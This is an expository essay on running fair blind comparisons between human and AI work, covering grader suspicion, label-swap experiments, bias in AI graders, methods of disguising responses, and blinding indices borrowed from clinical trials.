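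Dependence between answers can also help a single grader, who may notice a recurring phrase. But Golub and colleagues' evaluators, who each saw about 20 problems by GPT-5, were no more accurate at the end than at the beginning. However, the uniform rewriting had probably removed most repeated phrases, and the GPT-5 problems were mixed with human ones, with nothing to link them to each other.

A single slip can reveal that a machine wrote a whole set of answers. In OpenAI's benchmark, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If it did so in one of 21 exam answers that all carried the same candidate number, the grader would know that Grok had written the other 20 as well.

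## Whether suspecting a machine changes the score

A grader who has worked out which answers are the machine's may still mark them fairly. When graders are asked who they think produced each piece, the pieces they suspect are a machine's often get lower scores, but this doesn't show that suspicion lowered the scores. Graders who expect machines to do bad work may suspect a piece because it is poor. Or a single feature may cause both the suspicion and the low score. For example, a grader may take a formulaic structure as a sign of a machine, and would also mark it down in a person's essay.

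Suspected scripts can score lower on average than the others even when suspicion has no effect on the marks. Suppose half the scripts deserve 80 marks and half deserve 60, and the graders always give a script the mark it deserves. If they think machines write badly, and so suspect 70% of the weak scripts and 30% of the good ones, the suspected scripts will average 66 and the others 74. The averages can also be equal when graders are biased. If graders instead suspected 70% of the good scripts and 30% of the weak ones, the suspected scripts would deserve 74 on average and the others 66, and a penalty of eight marks for each suspected script would make the two averages equal.

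### Good work looks human

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online quiz in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, and could then name a favourite. People said a human had made their own favourite 76.6% of the time, while others said this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. Being a person's favourite added 22 percentage points to the chance that they called a picture human-made, after allowing for how often that person answered "human" and how human the picture looked to everyone.

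The figure was almost the same for AI pictures as for human ones, so people weren't simply recognising good human art. But they named their favourites after making all their guesses, and may have chosen from the pictures they already believed were human.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human". They rated the AI poems higher than the human ones (5.30 against 4.18) and took them for human more often (61% of the time against 55%). These results fit the idea that readers treat quality as a sign of a human author, but they don't prove it, because a reader can suspect a machine from the first line and mark the poem down before being asked who wrote it.

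In the same experiment, Porter and Machery told 466 other people, not always truthfully, who had written the poems. Those told that the poems were by named poets gave ratings 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program had written everything. Among the 230 people who were not told who wrote the poems, poems that a reader believed were written by a human scored 0.89 points higher than poems the same reader believed were written by AI.

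The 0.81 measures only the effect of a label on ratings, while the 0.89 may also include the effect of ratings on guesses, so the two figures don't show that belief about the author explains nearly all of the 0.89. The labels also named known poets, whose reputations may have contributed to the 0.81. Chen and colleagues compare the figures only for scale. They say that finding out whether belief affects enjoyment or the reverse would take an experiment that changes one of them while keeping the work the same.

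They do find some signs of bias. The link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it was strongest among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, at 25 percentage points, and weakest among those with the highest opinion, at 17. If people were only using a picture's quality to guess who made it, there would be no obvious reason for their opinion of AI art to matter.

If graders assume good work is human, a strong machine is partly protected from their bias against machines. Readers suspected AI had written 39% of the AI poems and 45% of the human ones. Even if suspicion lowered a poem's score by the full 0.81 points, the net effect under the bias formula given earlier would be only 0.05 points in the AI's favour. People who wrote weak poems would be most at risk of losing points this way.

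### The admissions officers' penalty

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* tries to separate suspicion from quality by statistical adjustment. The five admissions officers rated each essay's quality from 1 to 6 and their suspicion on another six-point scale. Each additional point of suspicion was associated with a quality rating 0.13 points lower.

An AI model had separately scored the essays on seven qualities, including grammar, clarity and evidence of leadership. Isley, Gaebler and Goel adjusted for these scores, the detector's classification of each essay as human or AI, and the applicant's background. The penalty fell only slightly, to 0.11 points per step, or about half a point between "very likely human" and "very likely AI". The detector's classification made no clear difference after they adjusted for suspicion and measured quality.

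We would expect this if the officers were reacting to their own beliefs about the author. But the adjustment is only as good as its measure of quality, the AI model's scores, which had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings. An officer may have disliked something those scores didn't reflect, such as a hackneyed anecdote, and also taken it as a sign of AI. The evidence for the harshest treatment also comes from few cases, since the officers chose "very likely AI" in only 22 of their 460 ratings.

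The researchers also looked at real admissions decisions from the 2023 and 2024 cycles. Before any adjustment, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Adjusting for about 400 measures of the applicant's record and background reduced the gap to 1.5 points, so most of the raw gap came from other differences between the applicants.

Adjusting for essay quality as well raised the penalty to 2.6 percentage points per essay, because the AI-written essays were better on average, which had hidden part of the penalty. Isley, Gaebler and Goel are more cautious about this figure, since using AI changes an essay's quality, and adjusting for something that AI use has changed can distort the estimate. The typical AI user submitted 2.3 AI-written essays, for a total penalty of about 3.5 percentage points without the quality adjustment or 6 with it.

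Even if the penalty is real, it may have causes other than prejudice against machine writing. The programme had banned generative AI. The admissions office didn't run the essays through a detector or systematically punish violations, but individual readers may have held a suspected violation against the applicant. They may also have reasoned that they could learn little about how well an applicant writes from an essay by ChatGPT.

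Neither reason applies to the machine in an open test, because the organisers included it to find out how good its work is. A grader might still penalise a human respondent who seemed to have used AI secretly. The admissions result is therefore good evidence that suspicion can matter to experienced readers, but a poor guide to how many marks a machine would lose in an open test.

### Identical work under different labels

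Researchers can avoid having to measure quality by showing everyone the same work and choosing at random which label each person sees. The quality is then the same under every label, and only chance decides which label the harsher graders see, so any difference in scores too large to be chance must come from the label.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested the effect of authorship labels using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For thirty of the styles, they paired the published English translation with a version by GPT-4 and asked 556 people which suited the style better. Some people saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and the rest saw the labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task. In a second study, fourteen AI models judged versions by all fourteen, again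 alongside Queneau's.

The table shows how often each group chose the AI version.

| Graders | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 AI models, judging GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 AI models, judging versions by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Among human graders, reversing the labels raised the AI version's share by 13.7 percentage points. This is the difference between two opposite labellings, so each moved the share only about half as far from the unlabelled result. That was still enough to turn a modest lead for GPT-4 into a rough tie, so labels can change the result of a close contest.

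The label marking a text as human-written named Queneau, so some people may have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern with plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those labels only on AI models.

The labels seemed to matter less when people could check the work against a rule. One exercise was a lipogram that had to avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's version breaks this rule nine times, and the translation never does. People chose GPT-4's version 39% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 18% when the label said a human had written it. Only about thirty people saw each set of labels, so the apparent reversal may be chance, but there is no sign that people excused the mistakes when the text was labelled as human.

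The largest set of experiments concerns creative writing. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes sixteen experiments by Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that AI had written a text, or helped to write it, lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, so a text that would otherwise get 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, describing the AI in human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty. Readers thought work involving AI was less authentic.

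Results for visual art are similar but uneven. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, a meta-analysis by De Rooij, pools experiments from between 2017 and 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*. An AI label had a small negative effect on how people felt about a work and how they valued it, and a moderate negative effect on the meaning they found in it. The size of the bias varied with the viewers' age and the style of the art, and the studies' results still differed considerably after De Rooij accounted for such factors.

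Labels can matter less when a text is meant to inform or persuade. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a policy expert, or left unlabelled. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made people think content was less accurate but had little effect on their other responses. Readers can apparently trust a text slightly less and still be persuaded by it.

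An AI label can even raise a score. In an experiment described by The Debrief, 433 people rated the credibility of social media posts about health, with or without a notice that the posts were AI-generated. The notice made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible. If graders reacted the same way, they would give lower marks to good machine answers and higher marks to bad ones. These effects could cancel out in the average, but the scores would be a less reliable guide to which machine answers were good.

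The bias may also depend on whether people think they are looking at a mixture of human and machine work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in the host only if they believed that the set included both human-written and AI-written profiles. Graders in a human-versus-machine test usually know that they are marking a mixture, so experiments in which each person sees a single text may understate the bias.

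On the other hand, a grader in a blind test can only suspect that a machine wrote an answer. If graders suspected machine work more often than human work by the same margin as the physicists who read research plans, the 6.2% penalty would shrink to about 3%. Also, most people in these experiments were ordinary readers judging stories, pictures and online posts. A law professor marking an answer about contract law has firmer standards, but may also feel more strongly about a machine that does the same job.

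### Observer bias in medical trials

Medical research gives some idea of the size of the effect, because researchers have measured how expert assessors' judgements change when they know which treatment a patient received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome in the same patients, such as whether a wound had healed. This is close to a label-swap experiment.

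The unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of the treatment by 36% on average, measured by the odds ratio. If the blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.50, the unblinded ones would typically put the figure at 0.32. The true exaggeration could be anywhere from 4% to 57%. A 2013 review by the same group found an average exaggeration of 68% in sixteen trials that used rating scales, with an even wider margin of error.

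*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, found no such effect. It compared blinded trials with unblinded trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. For outcomes that depended on an observer's judgement, the odds ratios in the two groups differed by a factor of 1.01, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.19.

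Both results can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues kept the patients the same and changed only what the assessors knew. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can also differ in their patients, doses and standards of care, and these differences can hide a bias or look like one. MetaBLIND's range also includes an average exaggeration of up to 14%.

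The trials also differed in kind. Researchers seldom use two sets of assessors, and those who do may be studying outcomes where they expect bias. The 36% may therefore come from trials with unusually subjective outcomes and hopeful assessors, while MetaBLIND covers a more typical mix. Bias could also average out to almost nothing even if it were large in some trials, absent in others and reversed in a few.

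The same could happen in human-versus-machine tests. Even if an average over many tests showed no bias, the graders in one test might still be biased, especially when judging something as subjective as style. The direction of the bias could also vary. Medical assessors often hope that the new treatment works, but a grader may hope either that the machine succeeds or that it doesn't replace the grader's own profession.

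### Automated graders

Haverals and Martin found that labels influenced AI graders more than human graders. Reversing the labels changed the thirteen models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, two and a half times as much as it changed people's. Every model was more biased than the human average. Without labels, they had no preference between Queneau and GPT-4. The models probably learned this bias from human writing, or from the human preferences that developers use in training.

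The models also changed their reasons to suit the label. In the second study, Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction version when the label was correct, and found them excessive when the label said that an AI had written them. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations, in which the same model justified its choice between the same two texts under opposite labels. The model switched to the other text in 32.5% of the pairs, though some of these switches would have happened anyway, since the models don't always give the same answer twice.

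When a model appealed to rule-following in both explanations, it used the argument to favour a different text in each about 30% of the time. For clarity, the figure was only 9%. An organiser who read just one explanation would probably see nothing wrong with it.

The label also swayed the models when the text had to follow a checkable rule, though such a rule seemed to protect people from this bias. The models chose GPT-4's faulty lipogram 29% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. One model praised it for leaving out the letter "e". These models date from 2025 or earlier. A current model would be much less likely to miscount letters, but it might still treat a human author more leniently.

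Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found that AI markers similarly tend to defer to whatever comes with an answer. They had five AI models mark answers to school and textbook physics questions. Without a reference solution, the models' combined marks differed from the human ones by an average of 13% of the marks available. When the researchers supplied a deliberately wrong solution, the difference rose to 32%, because the models marked down correct answers that didn't match it.

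Desai and colleagues showed that a recent model can often recognise AI writing without a label, so it could apply the same prejudice even in a blind test. Yeadon and colleagues' results for physics essays may be an example. Five human markers, who didn't know who had written each essay, gave the human essays an average of 66.2 out of 100 and the AI essays 66.4. The AI markers gave the AI essays lower marks than the human ones under nearly all the marking conditions. When the AI markers had no mark scheme, their combined marks were also further from the human markers' average for AI essays than for human essays, by 5.4 marks.

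These were different essays, not the same essays under different labels, so again we can't tell whether suspecting a machine affected the scores. The AI markers may have recognised AI writing and penalised it. They may equally have marked down vague claims or repetition that are more common in AI essays, as they would have in anyone's work. They may even have been right about the essays' quality.

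The equal average marks that human markers gave the human and AI essays are only weak evidence that the essays were equally good, because the markers barely agreed with each other. The average correlation between two markers' rankings was 0.05, where 0 means no agreement. They gave most scripts marks in or near the 60s, in no consistent order. The AI markers' rankings didn't match the human average either. But people and AI models agreed closely about the quality of scientific plots, where a marker can check for features such as labelled axes and sensible scales.

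A program may also favour its own work. Haverals and Martin note that earlier research had found AI graders favouring models from their own family. Yeadon and colleagues' AI markers showed the opposite tendency, although a bias towards familiar AI prose should have raised the AI essays' marks. Both findings could hold, because a model could score its own phrasing above a rival's and still score a person's above both. An organiser who uses one company's model to grade that company's respondent can't assume these tendencies cancel out.

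### When the source is evidence about quality

Graders sometimes have good reason to consider who wrote an answer. Suppose a grader has time to check only five of the thirty citations in a legal answer. If AI systems invent citations more often than lawyers do, knowing that an AI wrote the answer is a good reason to trust the other twenty-five less. A reader deciding whether to rely on the answer should take this into account.

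A grader's task is different, because the test is supposed to measure how good the machine's work is. Suspicion could affect the scores if, for example, a grader always gave a mark halfway between their impression of the work and the mark they expect from its source, say 60 for machines and 70 for people. If those are the true averages, the marks will be right on average, and individual marks may even be more accurate, because the expectation reduces the effect of errors in the grader's impression.

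But suppose the machine has improved, and both its work and the people's now deserve 75. The machine will get 67.5 and the people 72.5. The five-point gap comes entirely from the grader's expectations, and until those change, scores in later tests will reflect only half of any real improvement. Because AI systems are improving so fast, a grader's expectations can easily be a year or more out of date.

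In a test of quality, graders should take marks off for a citation they have found to be invented, but not for one they only suspect because machines often invent citations. If the unchecked citations matter, the organisers can have someone check them all, in both the human and the machine answers.

Sometimes the source is part of what people are judging. An admissions essay is supposed to show what the applicant can do, and a memoir loses much of its value if nobody lived the life it describes. A reader who enjoys a poem less after learning that a machine wrote it isn't necessarily mistaken, since part of the pleasure may have come from the sense of another person's experience. Berg and colleagues' finding about authenticity suggests that many readers feel this way.

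The same 6% drop in ratings can therefore be a bias in one test and a relevant finding in another. If a test is meant to measure whether a machine can write a poem as skilfully as a poet, the drop is a measurement error. If a publisher wants to know how much readers will enjoy a book with the machine's name on the cover, the labelled rating is the one that matters, and a blind test would give the wrong answer.

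## How respondents are disguised, and how to check that it worked

Removing the names from a piece of work is easy compared with removing the cues in the work itself, and each kind of disguise deals with only some of those cues.

| Step | Cues it removes | Cues it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Common template | Headings, layout, order of the parts | Wording, length, content |
| Enforced length limit | Length | Wording, content |
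| Delivering everyone's work together | Speed | Everything in the work itself |
| Rewriting everyone's work with a separate model | Phrasing, spelling, punctuation, tone | Ideas, accuracy, errors of substance |
| Asking the machine to write plainly | Emojis, odd characters, padding | Many habits of phrasing, accuracy, knowledge |
| Asking the machine to write as a person | Tone, formality | Statistical patterns in the wording, accuracy, knowledge |
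| Not telling graders that a machine took part | None, but graders are less likely to look for them | All of them |

### Templates, length limits and timing

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) combined several of these steps. It compared research proposals by 49 experts in natural language processing with proposals by an AI system that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts and the AI system received the same instructions and sample proposal, and followed the same seven-part template, which began with a title and ended with a fallback plan.

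The topic can also be a cue, because an AI allowed to choose its own might pick safer ones than people do. Si and colleagues therefore had each human writer pick one of seven topics and had the AI write a proposal on the same one. They also avoided sending a proposal to a reviewer from the writer's own institution, who might have recognised a colleague's idea.

They didn't equalise length. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. The shortest AI proposal had 706 words and the shortest human one 444, so anyone who knew this could have told that a proposal under 706 words came from a person. The reviewers read fewer than four proposals each on average, which gave them little chance to notice. In the diabetes study, the difference was much more obvious, because most of the clinicians ignored the suggested length. A limit works only if the organisers enforce it, for example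 with a form that rejects answers outside the range. Even then, an expert who can answer a question in forty words has to pad the answer to reach the minimum.

Delaying the delivery of answers hides the machine's speed. But Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, that speed affects how useful a system is and should be measured. Organisers can measure speed and still hide it by recording when each respondent finished and not showing graders the times.

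Burnell and colleagues also recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They recommend this to make the comparison fair, but it also removes cues that could identify the machine. For example, if only the machine can search the web, an answer full of recent references is probably the machine's.

### Rewriting everyone's work in one voice

The most thorough disguise in the table is style normalisation, which means rewriting all the human and machine work in one format and voice while keeping its content. Golub and colleagues did this in two stages for the game-theory problems in *Human or Machine?*, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The model first reduced each problem to a very terse summary of its game theory, then wrote a new word problem from that summary. The original solution still had to be correct for the new problem.

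Suppose a professor sets a problem about two rival ice-cream sellers on a beach, with a joke about seagulls and a hint in the last line. The summary might say only that two firms set prices at the same time, that the cheaper one gets all the customers, and that the student must find the equilibrium. It leaves out the joke because the solution doesn't need it. The second stage then turns the summary back into a problem that contains none of the professor's sentences.

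Some differences in form remained after the rewriting. The human problems averaged 149 words and those from GPT-5's long prompt averaged 188, probably because the AI problems had more background to describe. A normaliser that has to keep the content can't do much about this.

Si and colleagues used a lighter, single-stage method. They gave a language model each proposal and a sample in the target format, and told it to change only the wording and layout. It had to replace informal phrases but keep every section, example and data source. One instruction did change the content, because it told the model to replace any older version of Claude or of LLaMA, Meta's AI model, with the latest one, perhaps so that a proposal wouldn't look dated.

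Si then compared every human proposal with its original by hand to make sure nothing was lost. In a small trial, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

In the main study, 79 reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, so it matters how good these two checks were. According to the paper, Si had expected the AI to do better than the human experts. There is no sign that this affected the checking, but someone with no expectations would have been a better checker. The human writers would have been better still, because they know what they meant. The trial with the 50% result was small, and the reviewers' form didn't ask them to guess the source, so we can't tell from the study how many reviewers recognised the AI's proposals.

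### What rewriting can spoil

Rewriting suits a test in which style doesn't count, but graders in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, often consider structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. When Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' comments, they found complaints of broken formatting for about 5% of GPT-5's samples and of factual errors for about 2%.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models OpenAI tested in 2025, was especially good at formatting documents and laying out slides. It lost this advantage in plain text, where it was far behind the human experts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Converting everything to plain text would have hidden the source better, but Claude would probably have scored lower. It's hard to say how much lower, because the plain-text tasks come from different occupations.

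Rewriting can also add mistakes or remove them. Golub and colleagues left out problems that the software couldn't typeset, and corrected the AI's diagrams by hand so that they displayed properly. This was reasonable in a study of whether people could recognise the source, but in a scoring test the same repairs would have raised the machine's marks unfairly. A rewriting model may have a similar effect if it corrects a wrong sum along with the grammar, even when nobody has told it to.

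Rewriting by a language model probably also harms the human answers more than the machine answers. The model has little to change in another model's prose, but it may remove the phrases that made a good human writer's explanation clear. The human respondents would then score lower because of the disguise.

Rewritten human work may also look machine-made. If this raises graders' suspicion of every piece by the same amount, the gap between people and machine stays the same, as the bias formula showed. But the human scores no longer measure how well people do when nobody edits their work.

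### Asking the machine to write differently

Organisers can leave the human work alone and give the machine instructions instead. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long prompt to improve GPT-5's work on GDPval, and the prompt also removed some cues that the work was machine-made. They told GPT-5 to avoid emojis, unusual bullet points and a special hyphen that displays badly on some computers. They also told it to keep its covering message to four sentences, and to turn each page into an image and inspect it before submitting.

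More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares without the prompt, and none did with it. GPT-5's win rate against the human experts also rose by 5 percentage points with the prompt. The squares reveal that a machine made the PDF, but a client would also complain about them as a fault. The higher win rate may therefore come entirely from better work, not from graders being less suspicious.

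Asking the machine to pass as human is riskier. The long prompt in *Human or Machine?* gave GPT-5 the instructions an evaluator would use to catch AI-written problems, told it that being classified as human was "of paramount importance", and suggested the manner of a "severe, curt professor". Judging by the detection results, the prompt seems to have backfired. Similar prompts had seemed to help earlier models, and Golub and colleagues suggest that newer ones may over-interpret such detailed instructions. Persona prompts worked far better in Jones and Bergen's chats, but nobody was marking those answers for quality.

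### How GDPval blinds its graders

A GDPval grader sees the client's request, the reference files and the unlabelled work, and one comparison takes over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues hid only the models' names, because they wanted graders to see the work as the models produced it. They acknowledge that graders "may still have been able to infer model origins".

They also found that graders agreed with each other most about the weakest models. They explain that these models' work was easier to tell from a human expert's and less likely to win. Poor quality therefore helped graders recognise the models in 2025, and that cue should fade as models improve.

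Patwardhan and colleagues describe the blinding in the same words in the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In an ethics statement added to that version, they say they told all participants, including the graders, the purpose of the project. The graders therefore had good reason to expect AI work among the pieces they ranked.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a different team's study of how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use, reuses GDPval tasks but disguises the work more heavily. Its grader is a program, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Before grading, software extracts the content of each piece, makes images of it and masks the respondent's identity. The team also balances the order in which the human and AI work appears, in case the grader favours whatever comes first. The images let the grader judge the layout of the work,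 but they also leave visible any cues in the layout to who produced it.

### Whether to tell graders about the machine

Yu and colleagues didn't tell the specialists who graded MYCIN's prescriptions that one of the prescribers was a computer. Such secrecy is ethically difficult because graders give their time to a study without knowing its purpose. A lawyer might refuse to spend a week helping a company evaluate a system that could take over some of the lawyer's own work, but secrecy prevents the lawyer from making that choice. Patwardhan and colleagues did tell their graders, and they didn't regard GDPval as research on human subjects, because they were studying models. Organisers who record graders' guesses and test whether suspicion lowers their marks can't easily make that argument, because they are studying the graders too.

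One compromise is to tell graders in advance that the organisers are holding back some details, explain everything afterwards, and let anyone withdraw their scores. Another is to say that a set of work may or may not include work by AI, which is honest as long as the organisers use sets with and without it.

Keeping the machine's involvement secret is also less effective than it was in the 1970s, when few doctors would have expected a computer among the prescribers. Nobody told the exam markers at Reading about the AI scripts, but some still ran suspicious answers through online detectors.

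### Tasks that a program can mark

Graders' beliefs don't matter if a program does the scoring, because running code against a set of tests or comparing a number with an answer key gives the same result whether a person or a machine did the work.

But automatic marking has faults too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of coding tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If a test rejects correct code, the respondent loses the mark, whether human or machine. This can still distort the comparison if people and machines tend to solve the problem in different ways.

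A bigger drawback is that a test with only checkable answers might be fair to the machine but still leave out much of an expert's job. No program can look up whether an explanation would help a confused student, or whether a peer review picked out the right weakness in a paper. Burnell and colleagues make a similar point about creativity, which is hard to evaluate objectively because people disagree about what counts as high quality. They also warn that tests of separate mental abilities can't replace trying a system on the work it will do.

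Organisers can often split the marking of a task instead. In a legal memo, a clerk can check that the cited cases exist and that the dates are right, and the graders can judge the rest. Suppose the memo deserves 75 marks out of 100, and suspicious graders take off a tenth of the marks they would otherwise give. If the graders mark the whole memo, it loses 7.5 marks. If the clerk's checks account for 40 of the 100 marks, and the memo deserves 45 of the other 60, it loses 4.5.

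### Asking graders to guess

Organisers can check how well any disguise worked by asking the graders to guess who or what produced each piece. They should collect all the scores and lock them before asking for any guesses, then have the graders go through the pieces again. Otherwise, a grader who has to guess the source of the first piece will be looking for cues while scoring the second.

Golub and colleagues paid their evaluators for correct guesses, which encouraged them to use every cue they could find. A grader who is busy scoring may never notice those cues, so paid guesses give a better idea of what graders could detect than of what they suspected while scoring.

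Bang, whose simulations of trials with imperfect blinding appeared earlier, also devised an index for summarising the guesses. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note that research guidelines have endorsed it. In its simplest form, the index for each group of respondents is

(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses

where "all guesses" includes the "don't knows". It is 1 if every guess is correct, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if the two kinds are equally common. Suppose graders guess the source of 100 machine pieces and 100 human ones.

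| Pieces | Guessed "machine" | Guessed "human" | "Don't know" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by the machine | 60 | 25 | 15 | (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35 |
| 100 by people | 30 | 50 | 20 | (50 − 30) / 100 = 0.20 |

The two indices are most useful together, because half their sum is the sM − sH of the bias formula if a "don't know" counts as a suspicion of 0.5. Here the graders' average suspicion is 0.675 for the machine's pieces and 0.40 for the human ones, a difference of 0.275. If graders take 10 points off a piece when they are certain a machine wrote it, the machine loses 2.75 points relative to the people.

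Either index can mislead on its own, as the raw guesses did in the acupuncture trial described earlier. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* gives another acupuncture example. In it, 33 of 44 patients given the real treatment guessed that theirs was real, and so did 36 of 45 given a sham. If we count only these guesses, the indices are 0.50 and −0.60. The 0.50 looks like a serious failure of blinding, but the average of the two is −0.05.

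Researchers also disagree about how high the index can be before blinding has failed. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic adjustments, treats 0.30 or less as a sign of successful blinding. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, counts a group as unblinded from 0.2 upwards. The human pieces in the table, at 0.20, would pass the first rule and fail the second. Neither rule accounts for how much suspicion changes the scores. If certainty that a piece came from a machine lowered its score by 30 points instead of 10, a difference in suspicion of only 0.1 would lower the machine's score by 3 points.

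Averages can also hide differences between graders. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?* reports the index for three assessors in a massage trial. Overall, it was close to zero for both groups of patients, at 0.09 and −0.10. For one assessor, it was 0.27 for the treated patients and −0.23 for the others, so that assessor tended to think patients in both groups had been treated and could hardly tell the groups apart.

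Another assessor answered "I do not know" every time. The short formula would give 0, but Bang's full version uses the share of definite guesses that were correct, which can't be calculated here because the assessor made no definite guesses. The assessor may have had no idea, or may have suspected something and preferred not to say. Organisers can avoid this problem by asking for a probability from 0 to 100 instead of a yes-or-no guess, which also measures the level of suspicion directly.

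The trial was small, so the sum of the two overall indices could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.29 to 0.27. A small test can easily produce an index near zero even when graders have noticed something.

### When good work gives the source away

If a new drug works, patients who recover will tend to guess that they received it. Most of them will be right, even if the real and dummy tablets looked identical and nobody gave any hints. Their correct guesses show that the drug works, not that the blinding failed.

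The same thing can happen with graders. Suppose 70 of the machine's 100 pieces and 40 of the 100 human pieces are good, and the disguise has removed every other difference. The graders score all the pieces fairly. When the organisers then ask them to guess who wrote each piece, they assume that the machine wrote the good ones and people wrote the rest. The index is 0.40 for the machine's pieces and 0.20 for the human ones, slightly worse than the figures in the table, although the disguise was perfect and the scores were fair.

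If the graders assumed instead that people wrote everything good, as the poetry readers tended to, the indices would be −0.40 and −0.20. If they also noticed a cue in the machine's phrasing, it would push their guesses the other way, and the two effects could cancel out. An index of zero therefore doesn't prove that the disguise worked.

Organisers can partly separate the two by comparing pieces of equal quality. In the example, the graders suspect all the good pieces and none of the weak ones, so at each level of quality they suspect the machine and the people equally often. If they had suspected 80% of the machine's good pieces but only 50% of the people's, they would have been recognising the machine by something besides quality.

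The graders' scores aren't an ideal measure of quality for this purpose, because suspicion may already have changed them. A count of factual errors would be safer. The organisers could also show separate readers an extract that reveals the style but not whether the answer is right, such as the opening paragraph, and ask them to guess whether a human or the machine wrote it.

The guesses don't show how much suspicion changes the scores. For that, organisers need an experiment with swapped labels.

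### Panels that read only human work

Graders who expect a machine will sometimes mistake a person's work for a machine's. Organisers can measure how often this happens with control panels, whose graders get the same briefing as everyone else but read only human work. Every time these graders call a piece machine-made, it is a false alarm. If the briefing says that a set may or may not include AI work, it is true for them too.

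The false-alarm rate in a mixed set doesn't give the same information, because graders compare the pieces with each other. A few obvious machine answers can make everything else look human. Suppose graders suspect only 10% of the human work in mixed sets, but a control panel suspects 30% of the same pieces. The mixed-set graders probably suspected less because they had machine work to compare it with, not because they were better at recognising human writing in general.

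Control panels can also measure the side effects of a disguise. The organisers give one panel the human originals and another the rewritten versions. If suspicion rises from 20% to 45%, the rewriting has made people's work look machine-made. If the average mark also falls from 75 to 71, the rewriting has lowered people's scores by four points before any comparison with the machine. The organisers can also give a third panel the originals and tell it, truthfully, that people wrote them all. If its marks are higher than the first panel's, the possibility of a machine makes graders harsher.

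The organisers should assign graders to the panels at random, so that the suspicious ones don't all end up on one panel. They also need many guesses, because if 60 guesses give a false-alarm rate of 30%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%. The uncertainty is greater if only a few graders made all the guesses.
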